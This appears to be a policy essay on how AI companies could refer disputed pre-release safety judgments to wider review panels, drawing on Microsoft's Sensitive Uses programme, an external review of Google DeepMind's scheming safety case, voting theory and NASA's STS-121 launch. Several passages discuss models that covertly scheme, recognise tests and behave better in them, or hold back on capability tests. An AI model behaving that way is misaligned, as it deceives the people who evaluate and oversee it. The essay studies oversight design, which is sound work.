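An executive with discretion over referrals can act quickly, but can also choose not to refer a question, as Califf did when he declined to convene the panel his dispute board had urged. Such discretion seems close to normal practice in at least one AI company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that company's escalation procedures at 10 percent. Under the company's framework, senior people are involved throughout, and a leadership team can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model, but the framework does not set out an escalation procedure as such. Executives can also use a referral to protect themselves from criticism, by sending an awkward question to reviewers likely to give a convenient answer.

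An automatic trigger starts a referral without anyone having to object. That would have helped with GPT-4o, where no tester had named sycophancy as the problem. But people then argue about whether the trigger applies. On October 26, 2023, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review by their joint safety board before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Somebody still had to decide whether GPT-4 Turbo, announced eleven days later, required a review. Triggers based on test scores also give a team a reason to prefer tests on which its model scores just below the threshold.

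A combination would probably work best. Any employee could file a request, and a screener from outside the team that made the judgment would give written reasons for rejecting it. One member of the wider body could overrule the rejection. A few automatic triggers would cover serious questions that nobody had raised.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has run a triage of this general kind since at least 2018. Employees must report an AI system to its Sensitive Uses programme if the system's foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) illustrates with examples:

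- It could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory might.
- It could restrict people's human rights, as computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training module for other organisations, describes what happens next. The report goes to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee who promotes the company's AI policies in their part of the business. The Champ gathers the facts with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and checks whether a past decision already covers the case. If none does, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of experts. The company's senior leaders make the final decision on novel,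 high-impact cases.

The module's example is a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group decided on each use separately, so it could reject one and still allow the others. It rejected the use at traffic stops as premature, because the technology makes mistakes in uncontrolled settings and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, with human control and staff training.

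By 2023 the wider body was called the Sensitive Uses Panel and included experts in engineering, research, human rights, policy and law, according to Microsoft's *Governing AI*. At the end of a review, the programme's staff issue requirements that the project must meet to go ahead, though they can also turn it down.

The caseload has grown quickly. The figures below come from *Governing AI*, the 2026 report and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024.

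| Period | Sensitive Uses cases |
|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2023 | Almost 150 |
| Calendar year 2023 | 300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
| All cases from 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 |

The rate rose from under 14 cases a month in the earliest of these periods to more than 37 in the latest. Generative AI accounted for 77 percent of the cases in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). In the year to June 2026, more than 30 percent of cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent involved systems made for particular customers.

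These cases are left after a coarser sorting, in which employees answer a few factual questions about a product and software routes them to the requirements that apply. In the same year, Microsoft's staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, compared with more than 1,300 in 2024. There was roughly one Sensitive Uses case for every five or six generative AI reviews, although some Sensitive Uses cases concern other kinds of AI. Self-reported answers are a weak point, since a team can misunderstand a question or answer it optimistically, and Microsoft has added quality checks.

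Microsoft does not appear to have published how many of the 450 cases reached the Panel. It has written only that "particularly high-impact" or novel cases go there. The nearest figure comes from its security response centre, which received more than 11,000 reports in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them, about 5 percent, to full AI safety or security cases. That is a poor substitute, because many of the other reports may have had nothing to do with AI. Outsiders can't tell how strict the triage is, because Microsoft's description would fit a panel that saw five cases a year or one that saw a hundred.

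The programme also differs from a referral in that it selects cases because they are important or new, whether or not anyone disagrees about them. This catches mistakes on which a whole team agrees, but does less for a specialist who disputes a conclusion about a model's general abilities. Microsoft has a separate trigger for reviewing those abilities. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a policy under which models with a high or critical risk in areas such as biological weapons get further review before deployment, while those with a low or medium risk can go ahead with appropriate safeguards. If the dispute is whether a model's risk is medium or high, the people who rate it medium also exempt it from that review.

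### Four tests for a question

A screener at the hypothetical AI company could ask four questions about each request. Could the answer change the release or its conditions? Do informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence? Can the wider body add knowledge or independence? Can the answer arrive in time?

In the original example, only the biological judgment was in dispute. Suppose colleagues now also object to the other three judgments, three weeks before the launch. A tester thinks the graders should have counted five successful attacks on the safeguards per 1,000 attempts instead of three, although the company's limit is 20. A researcher suspects that the model recognises tests for misaligned behaviour and behaves better in them. An engineer thinks the monitors miss too much misuse, but has not read the latest trial.

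| Disputed judgment | Could change the release | Informed disagreement | Wider body adds something | In time | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if existing data suffice | Refer it |
| Safeguards | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Correct the count |
| Misaligned behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Restrict or postpone the release |
| Monitoring | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Show the engineer the trial |

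The tester may well be right about the count, but the company would release the model with the same safeguards either way. Small changes to the release conditions do matter, however. Ziosi and colleagues write that deployment decisions are hard partly because there are many possible release strategies. That variety also means an answer can be useful without stopping a launch. It might lead the company to limit the model to vetted customers or add a filter.

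The biological question passes this test only while the company plans to use weaker safeguards for a model below the threshold. If it decides to use the stronger ones anyway, the answer no longer affects this release, and the company can skip the referral, as Murati did with GPT-4 Turbo. The company should compare the burden of the stronger safeguards with that of the review before it assembles a panel.

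A meeting may be enough to check that both sides have seen the same evidence. The specialist should read the transcripts of the novices' attempts, and the head of the biology team should hear which ones the specialist would have graded differently. This will settle some disputes. The screener shouldn't go by the number of people on each side, because one virologist may know more about a virus than ten software engineers who disagree. This test can also miss questions on which people agree only because none of them has looked, so it can't replace automatic triggers.

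The value of a wider review depends on what is wrong with the first judgment. If the biology team lacked expertise, the company needs outside biologists. If the team had the expertise but was under pressure to meet the launch date, a board committee might be enough, even if its members know little biology. Neither would help much if no one has the missing data, as with the amount of dystrophin a Duchenne patient needs. A panel can then report only that the question is open, which may still be useful if the first decision-maker has treated it as closed. But a company gains very little by referring the question to more senior colleagues from the same circle.

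The timing test needs the most care. Five biologists could reread the transcripts in a week, but a new trial with novices might take months. The researcher's suspicion about misaligned behaviour would also take a long time to investigate, as Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI suggests. A screener who applied the test mechanically would reject that suspicion, possibly the most serious of the four objections, because it was too hard to investigate before the launch.

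If an important question meets every test for referral except timing, the company has a reason to change the schedule or restrict the release. How far it should go depends on whether it can undo a mistake. Withdrawing a model that runs on the company's own servers prevents further use but doesn't reverse harm already done, and even withdrawal is impossible once the company has published the model's files for anyone to download.

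### A worked example

Whether a referral is worthwhile depends mostly on how long it delays the release. The following numbers are invented to show which quantities matter.

Twelve reviewers each spend 25 hours on a question at $200 an hour, which costs $60,000. The referral also delays the release by five days, and the company loses $2 million in income each day, or $10 million in total. The whole referral costs $10.06 million, and the reviewers' time accounts for about 0.6 percent of that.

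Now suppose that 10 percent of referrals turn a release into a hold, and that 80 percent of those reversals are right. A right one saves $500 million in harm, after subtracting the cost of the hold itself. A wrong one costs $50 million, which is the same as another 25 days of delay. An average reversal is then worth

0.8 × $500 million − 0.2 × $50 million = $390 million.

Only one referral in ten leads to a reversal, so the expected gain from a referral is $39 million, or $28.94 million after the $10.06 million cost. A referral breaks even when the chance of a reversal is about 2.6 percent, which is the $10.06 million cost divided by the $390 million value of a reversal. The company therefore only has to judge whether the chance is better than about one in 39, and doesn't need to know whether it is 5 or 15 percent.

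Changing one input at a time gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Cost | Net | Break-even reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 10.06 | +28.94 | 2.6% |
| Review causes no delay | 39.0 | 0.06 | +38.94 | 0.015% |
| Delay lasts 20 days | 39.0 | 40.06 | −1.06 | 10.3% |
| Each day costs $10 million | 39.0 | 50.06 | −11.06 | 12.8% |
| Only half of reversals are right | 22.5 | 10.06 | +12.44 | 4.5% |
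| A right reversal saves $100 million | 7.0 | 10.06 | −3.06 | 14.4% |
| Only 1% of referrals lead to a reversal | 3.9 | 10.06 | −6.16 | 2.6% |

With everything else unchanged, a referral still breaks even when only about 27 percent of the reversals are right, because a right reversal saves ten times what a wrong one costs. The result is much more sensitive to delay. The gain disappears after about 19 days, so a review that took the NRC's new maximum of 21 business days, roughly 29 calendar days, would lose about $19 million if the release waited throughout.

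Most of the cost disappears if the reviewers can work while the company finishes other tests. The break-even rate then falls to one reversal in 6,500 referrals. This is a strong argument for referring a question as soon as the disputed result exists.

The break-even rate applies to each question separately. Suppose a company refers ten questions, one with an even chance of reversal and nine with a 1 percent chance each. Referring all ten makes a profit overall, but each of the nine loses about $6 million on average, so a careless screener could still have a good overall record.

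### What the sum leaves out

The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, but different people bear them. The company pays for the delay, while the public may suffer most of the harm. If the company expected to bear only $100 million of the $500 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, a referral would lose the company $3.06 million, even though it would be worth $28.94 million overall. An executive could calculate correctly and still refuse the referral, so the person who selects questions shouldn't be responsible for the product's revenue.

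The figure of $2 million a day does not include what users lose when a useful model arrives late. If the model helps defenders find security flaws, a delay can itself be dangerous. A competitor might also release an equally capable model during the hold, which would reduce the harm that the hold prevents. The cost of delay may also rise unevenly. Five days might cost almost nothing in a quiet month but lose the company a large contract in a busy one.

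An average of $500 million can also come from a very small chance of a disaster. A one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a $500 billion loss is worth $500 million on average, but in the other 999 cases the hold prevents nothing. Even afterwards, the company could not tell whether it had been right, because nobody sees the harm that a withheld model would have done. A company therefore could not easily check the 80 percent figure against its own history. Many people would also object to putting a price on harm that includes deaths.

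The reversal rate is also uncertain, and no AI company appears to have published one. METR's two autumn 2026 reviews did not change Anthropic's overall risk rating, so 10 percent could be too high. But the reviews also found weaknesses that matter for later models, and the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

Reviewers can also make things worse by wrongly confirming the first answer, because staff may then stop looking for the problem. Having a wider review body will change how people behave even before anyone refers a question to it. The biology team may test more carefully because others might check its work, or less carefully because it expects them to catch its mistakes.

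### Finding the reviewers

At $200 an hour, 300 hours of expert time is cheap, but the experts may not have the time. If each of the twelve can spare ten hours a month, each has 120 hours a year, enough for four referrals. OpenAI's board committee, with four part-time directors, would have even less capacity.

Microsoft's caseload shows why most requests can't get a full panel. At 300 hours each, 450 cases would take 135,000 hours, or about 75 people working full-time for a year. In 2023 Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time, and they had many other duties. The company saves effort by reusing past decisions. Its Emerging Technologies programme also writes guidance on new kinds of capability, such as AI agents that operate a computer, before formal policy covers them. An AI company could likewise reuse panel decisions on disputes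 about method. Once a panel has decided how many attempts a model should get at a laboratory task, the next team can follow that decision.

Queues add to the delay. In the simplest textbook model, requests arrive at random, one panel handles them one at a time, and the length of a review varies widely. The average time from request to answer is then the average length of a review divided by the share of time the panel is free. If reviews average five days, an answer takes ten days on average when the panel is busy half the time, 25 days when it is busy 80 percent of the time, and 50 days at 90 percent. If every review took exactly five days, the average wait before a review began would be half as long, but it would still rise steeply as the panel got busier.

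In the worked example, the gain disappeared after about 19 days. Under this model, delays reach that length when a panel is busy about three-quarters of the time. Real delays would probably be longer, because requests bunch together in the weeks before a launch.

Deadlines help, but they can also give people a reason to delay. If the release goes ahead whenever the panel misses its deadline, people who want to launch benefit from handing over documents late. The company can prevent this by counting the panel's time only from when it has the documents it needs. If the release waits for the panel, the objectors benefit from a slow review, so the panel needs the power to finish without them. Either way, the company should set a date by which staff must normally object, counted from when they can see the test results. Objections based on new evidence should be exempt, since that evidence may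 turn up the day before launch.

A cap on the number of referrals, say six a year, would protect the reviewers from overload and make the screener compare requests with one another. But the seventh request could be the most serious, and staff who expected the cap to be reached might file early, before they had good evidence. Limiting each person to one open request would prevent most floods of requests with less risk. If a company still wants an overall cap, any member of the wider body should be able to override it for a question about possible severe harm.

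The better investment is probably a small reserved team. Five experts who each kept 20 hours a week free, for 50 weeks a year, would cost $1 million at the same hourly rate, the cost of only half a day of delay in the example. They would sometimes have no case to review. That spare time would keep the queue short when three disputes arrived in the same week, though a manager might see it as waste. Between cases, the experts could read test plans and learn the company's systems so that they would not start from nothing when a dispute arrived.

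A standing team has drawbacks. The company may not find five suitable biologists willing to give up half their week, and it would need different experts for cyberattacks or misaligned behaviour. Reviewers who work with the same staff for years may also become reluctant to contradict them. Fixed terms would help, as would a mixed panel with two reviewers from the standing team and the rest from a list of outsiders.

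## Answering one question without reopening the release

A panel can settle the disputed biological judgment separately only if the company knows which of its other judgments depend on the answer. A safety case is a good place to look, because writing one requires stating how the judgments depend on each other.

### A safety case as a tree of claims

A safety case starts with one main claim, such as that a model is safe enough to release to the public with certain safeguards. That claim branches into narrower claims that support it, and those branch into still narrower ones, down to evidence such as test results. A reviewer can examine one claim separately if no claim on another branch relies on it.

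The effect of a failed claim also depends on how the claims combine. If the main claim needs every claim beneath it, one failure defeats it, but if any one of them would be sufficient, the main claim stands as long as one holds.

Google DeepMind used both kinds of connection in a safety case it published in May 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both.

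If a reviewer had found that Gemini did have situational awareness, the conclusion would still have held as long as the model lacked the necessary stealth. But a finding that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth would have meant that the stealth tests no longer supported the conclusion, even if every result was correct.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

An outside team tested that last point. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's case, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). That comes to roughly 620 hours, about twice the time allowed for a referral in the worked example. The reviewers had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind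 clarified the case's main claim before they started and could comment on their draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for finding any credible doubt that could change a safety case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The group then checked the logic, worked out how an AI model inside the company could cause severe harm, and searched for counterexamples to the claims the argument depended on most. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against parts of the original case.

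The reviewers tested several claims, including that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had inferred from this claim that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little more than a short paragraph supporting the claim, and they offered two counterexamples in which nobody had needed stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

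CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A control that misses an honest mistake could presumably also miss a deliberate change that looks like one, so both cases are relevant even though Google DeepMind could object that they were accidents.

The reviewers were somewhat more favourable about the tests. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached a similarly split conclusion about situational awareness.

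The reviewers spent much of their time on matters the company could have settled in advance. They had to write their own definition of severe harm and description of the system. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the safety case had informed any release. Barrett and colleagues also report that many of the reviewers' eventual concerns had already come up in the first solo reading, especially among the more experienced members. A small, experienced panel with clear definitions could therefore probably test one claim much faster.

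The review appeared in April 2026, and Google DeepMind had expected its case to hold only for immediate successors within about four months. Even to answer one question, the panel should read the whole case, because the six reviewers could not have known which claims mattered most without doing so.

### When one answer changes the others

In the hypothetical company, whether the safeguards suffice depends on the biological judgment. Suppose the company accepts up to 20 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts for a model below the biological threshold, but only four for a model above it. If the panel finds that the model is above the threshold, the dispute over the number of successful attacks matters, because the safeguards would pass with the graders' count of three but fail with the tester's count of five.

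The panel's reasons also affect whether other test results are in doubt. If it finds that the graders misread some biology answers, the tests for misaligned behaviour are unaffected. But if it finds that the model recognised the biology tests and held back, the model may have done the same in the tests for misaligned behaviour.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid argue that engineers must assess how every challenge to a safety case affects the original argument. For a referral, this suggests that the company should re-examine any judgment that relied on the answer the panel has changed, or on evidence or a method the panel has rejected. If a judgment changes, the company should also re-examine whatever relied on that judgment. All other judgments stay in force.

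| Panel's finding | Safeguards | Misaligned behaviour | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, for the team's reasons | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Above it, because graders misread answers | Re-examine | Stands | Re-examine |
| Above it, because testers gave the model too few attempts | Re-examine | Re-examine if its tests had the same fault | Re-examine |
| Above it, because the model held back | Re-examine | Re-examine | Re-examine |

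Monitoring is on the list whenever the answer changes because the company would presumably want its monitors to catch more misuse if the model is more dangerous. The rule can also apply when the panel confirms the answer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but gave Anthropic's safeguards less credit, so any other judgment that relied on those safeguards would have been worth rechecking.

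Re-examining a judgment need not take long. While the panel works, the safeguards team can test against the stricter limit to learn whether the safeguards would suffice if the model is above the threshold. If they would, the judgment holds whatever the panel concludes, so the two questions are separate.

Sometimes the tracing will show that nearly everything depends on the disputed judgment. This is more likely at a company that forms one overall impression from many tests. In that case, the company should admit that it is reviewing the whole release and give the reviewers the time and authority to do so.

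### The doctrinal paradox

A panel can accept two judgments and still oppose the release, even when the judgments are independent. Suppose the release requires two claims, P and Q, to be true, and three reviewers consider both.

| | P: below the biological threshold | Q: risk from misaligned behaviour is low | Release (requires both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
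| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 2–1** | **Yes, 2–1** | **No, 2–1** |

Each reviewer is consistent, but different majorities support P and Q, and only Reviewer 1 belongs to both. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) first described this problem in courts, where most of the judges may find that a contract existed and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most also conclude that the defendant is not liable. The problem later became known as the doctrinal paradox.

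List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a group cannot always reach complete and consistent answers if its method meets three conditions. The method must accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and decide every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim. To guarantee complete and consistent answers, a group must drop at least one of these conditions. It can, for example, vote only on P and Q and let those results determine the release.

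The panel could also avoid contradictory answers by requiring a larger majority. List (2012) explains in *Judgment aggregation* that a threshold above two-thirds is enough in a case like this one. With three reviewers, that means unanimity, and the panel in the table would then have no collective answer to any of the questions. A release that had to wait for an answer would be delayed indefinitely.

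### A body that hears only one claim

Suppose the company asks these reviewers only about P. They answer yes by two to one, the agreed judgment on Q stands, and the company releases the model. The company may never learn that two of the three reviewers would have stopped the release.

The panel has still properly answered the question. But the company should tell the public that the panel voted two to one that the model is below the biological threshold, not that the panel approved the release.

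Whoever chooses the question also gains some influence over the result, because this panel would approve either claim but reject the release. Reviewer 2, who believes P but fears the release, has a reason to vote against P anyway. The NRC allows its panels to write a separate memo about concerns outside the question, and a memo like that would let Reviewer 2 object honestly.

Voting on claims lets experts stick to what they know, and staff can see what to fix when a claim is voted down. The panel above, by contrast, would reject the release without a majority for any particular reason. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) found in *Democratic answers to complex questions* that voting on claims is always better if the aim is to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, it is still usually better, but a direct vote on the outcome is sometimes more reliable.

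The main argument for voting on the outcome is that it is more cautious, because a reviewer with a serious doubt about any claim votes against the release. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, provide a model that shows how much this caution costs. Suppose each of three reviewers, working independently, judges each claim correctly 80 percent of the time. Their formulas then give these results:

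| Method | Approves the release when both claims are true | Approves the release when one claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each claim | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| Vote on the release | 70.5% | 6.9% |

Voting on the release prevents a few wrong approvals but blocks many more good releases. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, it is better than voting on the claims only when a wrong approval is more than four times as bad as a wrong refusal. In the worked example on costs it was ten times as bad, which favours voting on the release. But if only one model in ten is unsafe, wrong approvals have fewer chances to occur, and voting on the claims is better even at that ratio.

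These figures depend on reviewers making independent mistakes, but biologists who trained in the same field and read the same transcripts may well make the same mistakes. How often the paradox arises outside theory is also uncertain, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes its practical importance as unclear. In the three-reviewer model, the two methods disagree about 10 percent of the time when both claims are true and 2.5 percent of the time when one is false.

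Kornhauser and Sager argue in *The One and the Many* (1993) that neither method is always better. They recommend that judges hold a "metavote" on which one to use, after discussing factors such as whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. An AI company should choose the method before anyone knows how the reviewers lean. Otherwise, it may choose the one that produces the result it wants.

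In a true referral, the panel should vote on the claim, because a vote on the release would reopen everything the company meant to leave alone. Choosing what to vote on becomes a practical problem when a company sends the same panel two claims at once.

### Model terms of reference

The following terms would suit the biological dispute, given that the launch is three weeks away and the panel has five outside biologists. Someone outside the biology team should draft them and show them to both the team leader and the specialist. If the two cannot agree on the wording, they have probably not yet identified what they disagree about.

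| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Is this version of the model below the company's biological capability threshold, for users who have the tools included in the public release? |
| Outside the question | The panel does not decide the other three safety judgments or the launch. Members may send concerns about them to the executive responsible for the release, in a separate memo. |
| Evidence | The panel considers the test plan, every transcript and grade from the trial with novices, the specialist's objection and the team's reply. The cut-off is noon on the day the review begins. |
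| Standard of review | The panel decides afresh what the results show. It accepts the threshold as company policy defines it. |
| Hold | The company does not release the model to the public before the panel answers. Internal tests and work on safeguards continue. |
| Deadline | The panel answers within seven business days of receiving all the evidence. If it does not, the hold continues and the board's safety committee decides within two more. |
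| Possible answers | The panel answers "below", "at or above" or "the evidence cannot settle it", by majority, with reasons and any dissent. If it gives the third answer, it names a test that could settle the question. |
| Force | The company must accept the answer to the question. It treats the third answer as "at or above" until someone runs the test. The executive still decides on the release. |
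| Wider inquiry | The panel may ask to go further if evidence that is new, or that staff had left out, could change the answer or undermine another judgment, or if the question rests on a false assumption. The drafter replies within one business day, with reasons. Signs of immediate severe danger go straight to the board's safety committee. |
| Expiry | The answer applies to this version, with these tools. It lapses if either changes significantly or if testers find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. |

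A cut-off date stops either side from submitting new arguments right up to the last afternoon. The panel should not have to ignore a dangerous result that arrives the morning after the cut-off, so the terms allow a wider inquiry if someone other than the panel approves it. This is meant to avoid both the narrowness the Supreme Court rejected in *Yamaha* and the drift Reyna complained of in EcoFactor's case.

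The third possible answer keeps reviewers with poor evidence from having to guess. But cautious reviewers could choose it every time, since nobody would blame them for wanting more data. Requiring reviewers to name a decisive test discourages this a little and gives the company something to do next.

Seven business days would leave eight before the launch to re-examine the safeguards if necessary. The hold would then not delay the launch unless the work overran. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case list conditions for reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. The company could add these conditions to the expiry clause.

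### How closely to review the first answer

The biology team may have followed its test plan exactly, so a panel that checked only the procedure would find nothing wrong. A panel asked whether the team's conclusion was reasonable might also accept it, because competent biologists could disagree about what the results show. A panel that decided the question itself might find the model above the threshold.

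The FDA applied the first two standards in its dispute over eteplirsen. The board mainly reviewed the process, and the commissioner asked whether the evidence could support Woodcock's answer. Both inquiries were useful, but Unger wanted to know whether the answer was right. A company whose panel will apply only those two standards should tell its staff so, or they will expect the panel to decide whether the answer is right.

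Deciding the question afresh takes more time and expertise, and the new answer can be worse than the old one. It is still the best approach for most disputes about a dangerous capability, because the company needs to know what the model can do. Checking only whether the first decision was reasonable makes more sense when the first decision-maker knows much more than any available reviewer and the company can easily reverse a mistake. Checking only the procedure is enough when the only complaint is that the team skipped a step.

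### Holds and binding answers

The cases in the earlier sections combined holds and binding force in quite different ways.

| Case | Hold during the review | Force of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen appeal | Full in practice, for about two months | Board advised, and the commissioner ruled |
| Astra's cybersecurity level | Partial, on work that did not meet new security rules | OpenAI applied its own finding, then decided separately on release |
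| Peck's dissent on Diablo Canyon | None | Panel advised, and a manager decided |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | None | Advisory |
| EcoFactor rehearing | Panel's whole opinion suspended | Binding |

A full hold protects the public best if the model is dangerous, but it is also the most expensive choice if the model is not. It is hard to avoid when a company plans to publish the model's files. It can also harm people who need the product, as the hold on the drug eteplirsen may have done.

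A partial hold is often better when the company can restrict the disputed danger. It could release the hypothetical model on time with the safeguards for models above the biological threshold, then relax them if the panel finds that the model is below it. Anthropic did something comparable with its first Mythos-class models. This would not have worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, because its faults were not limited to one subject.

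Proceeding without a hold is reasonable if the possible harm is small and quick to undo, though even the GPT-4o update was live for several days before OpenAI withdrew it. Without a hold, the review's answer may come too late to help with any model but the next one, as METR's did for Mythos 5.

The argument for making the outside panel's answer advisory is that the panel has only some of the relevant information. The executive may know that a competitor's model already gives the same dangerous help, or that defenders urgently need this one. But if the executive can also reject the panel's finding about biology, the company has spent time and money on an opinion it can ignore. Requiring the company to publish its reasons for a rejection would help, although it might redact the important ones.

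A company can avoid much of this dilemma by making the panel's answer to the disputed question binding but leaving the release decision to the executive. If the panel finds that the model is above the threshold, the executive may no longer treat it as below, but can still release it with stronger safeguards, limit it to certain customers or withhold it. OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this way.

This arrangement works only if the policy attaches real requirements to each answer. If the policy requires nothing more of a model above the threshold than of one below it, an executive can accept the panel's finding without changing anything.

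## Who answers for the result

When a panel's answer to one question is binding and an executive still decides on the release, each can blame the other if something goes wrong. Suppose the five outside biologists find that the hypothetical model is below the threshold, the executive releases it, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen. The executive can truthfully say that independent experts settled the biological question, the biologists that they answered one question and never approved a launch, and the head of the biology team that the panel took the question away from the team.

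Outsiders are useful because they have no stake in the launch, but for the same reason they rarely have to deal with its consequences. A company can't remove this problem entirely, though it can decide beforehand who answers for which part of the result.

### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | Who answers for the disputed judgment | Who answers for the release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
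| Executive decides after advice | Executive | Executive | Nobody else may learn what the advice was |
| Wider body's answer binds | Wider body | Executive, within the limits the answer sets | Executive can blame the panel |
| Executive may overrule with written reasons | Wider body, or the executive who overrules it | Executive | Reasons can become a formality |

The first arrangement is attractive because it makes one person responsible for everything. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works this way. But if the advice stays private, an executive who ignored a clear warning can later describe it as one opinion among many.

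A binding answer prevents that, provided the reviewers are willing to take responsibility for their mistakes. They should put their names on their answer. Outside experts may then ask the company to protect them from lawsuits, which is reasonable as long as the protection does not depend on the answer they give.

Requiring an executive to give written reasons for overruling a panel works only if someone with power over the executive reads them. At OpenAI, that could be the board committee that can delay a release.

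A binding answer suits disputes about facts, because seniority doesn't help an executive read a laboratory transcript. The third arrangement is better for disputes about acceptable risk, where someone has to take responsibility for exposing other people to danger. NASA came close to this arrangement in 2006, when the head of the agency decided to launch a space shuttle even though two senior officials had formally voted against it.

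### The launch of STS-121

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. On the next flight, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off another part of the tank. NASA removed that part but kept 37 smaller foam structures, called ice/frost ramps, which prevent ice from forming on metal brackets. A new design for the ramps had failed in the wind tunnel, so managers decided to fly a few missions with the old one.

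Harwood (2006) reports in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that engineers rated the danger from the ramps "probable/catastrophic", which made the next mission, STS-121, the first shuttle flight with a risk that NASA formally classed as unacceptable. At the flight readiness review, which ended on June 17, 2006, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both voted "no-go". A lower-level engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

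Two days later, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) repeated in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying, but added that they believed the crew could return safely. O'Connor feared that foam would damage the heat shield too badly for the astronauts to repair. NASA would then lose the shuttle, but the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue.

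Neither man appealed. Both signed the certificate of flight readiness, crossed out the sentence stating that they concurred with the mission, and wrote in their objections by hand. Scolese added that he would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the station. O'Connor had a procedural reason as well, since an appeal would have gone to NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, who had attended the review and already accepted the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that O'Connor had voted "no-go" partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin. He thought the head of the agency could accept such a risk, but the shuttle programme should not do so by itself.

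The reviewers had in effect separated two questions, whether foam might destroy the shuttle and whether it might kill the crew, and they disagreed only about the first. But the answers were partly linked, because a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor conceded that there would be no time to change them. NASA could also have asked Russia to send its Soyuz capsules.

Griffin told reporters that "advisors advise" and that he, as administrator, had the obligation to decide, according to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He thought the engineers had rated the risk too high, since the ramps had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights. NASA also had to finish the station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. He acknowledged that he was risking the whole programme, because he would not wish to continue it after another major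 accident.

In an interview quoted in Harwood's *Shuttle readiness review begins; update on bolts* (2006), Griffin put the odds of catastrophic damage at about 1 in 400 or 500. The worst case required an unusually large piece of foam to come off at the worst moment and hit the worst place. He compared these odds with the 1 in 200 he gave for the danger from tiny meteorites and orbital debris.

The engineers' rating meant a 50-50 chance of catastrophe over 100 flights. If the risk was the same each time, that is about 1 in 145 per flight, or 11 percent over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned. Griffin's odds, if he meant them per flight, come to 3 or 4 percent over the same 17. Since NASA admitted its models were very uncertain, the two sides' estimates were closer than the word "probable" suggests. Much of their disagreement was about whether finishing the station was worth the risk,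 a proper question for the head of the agency.

### What the record made possible

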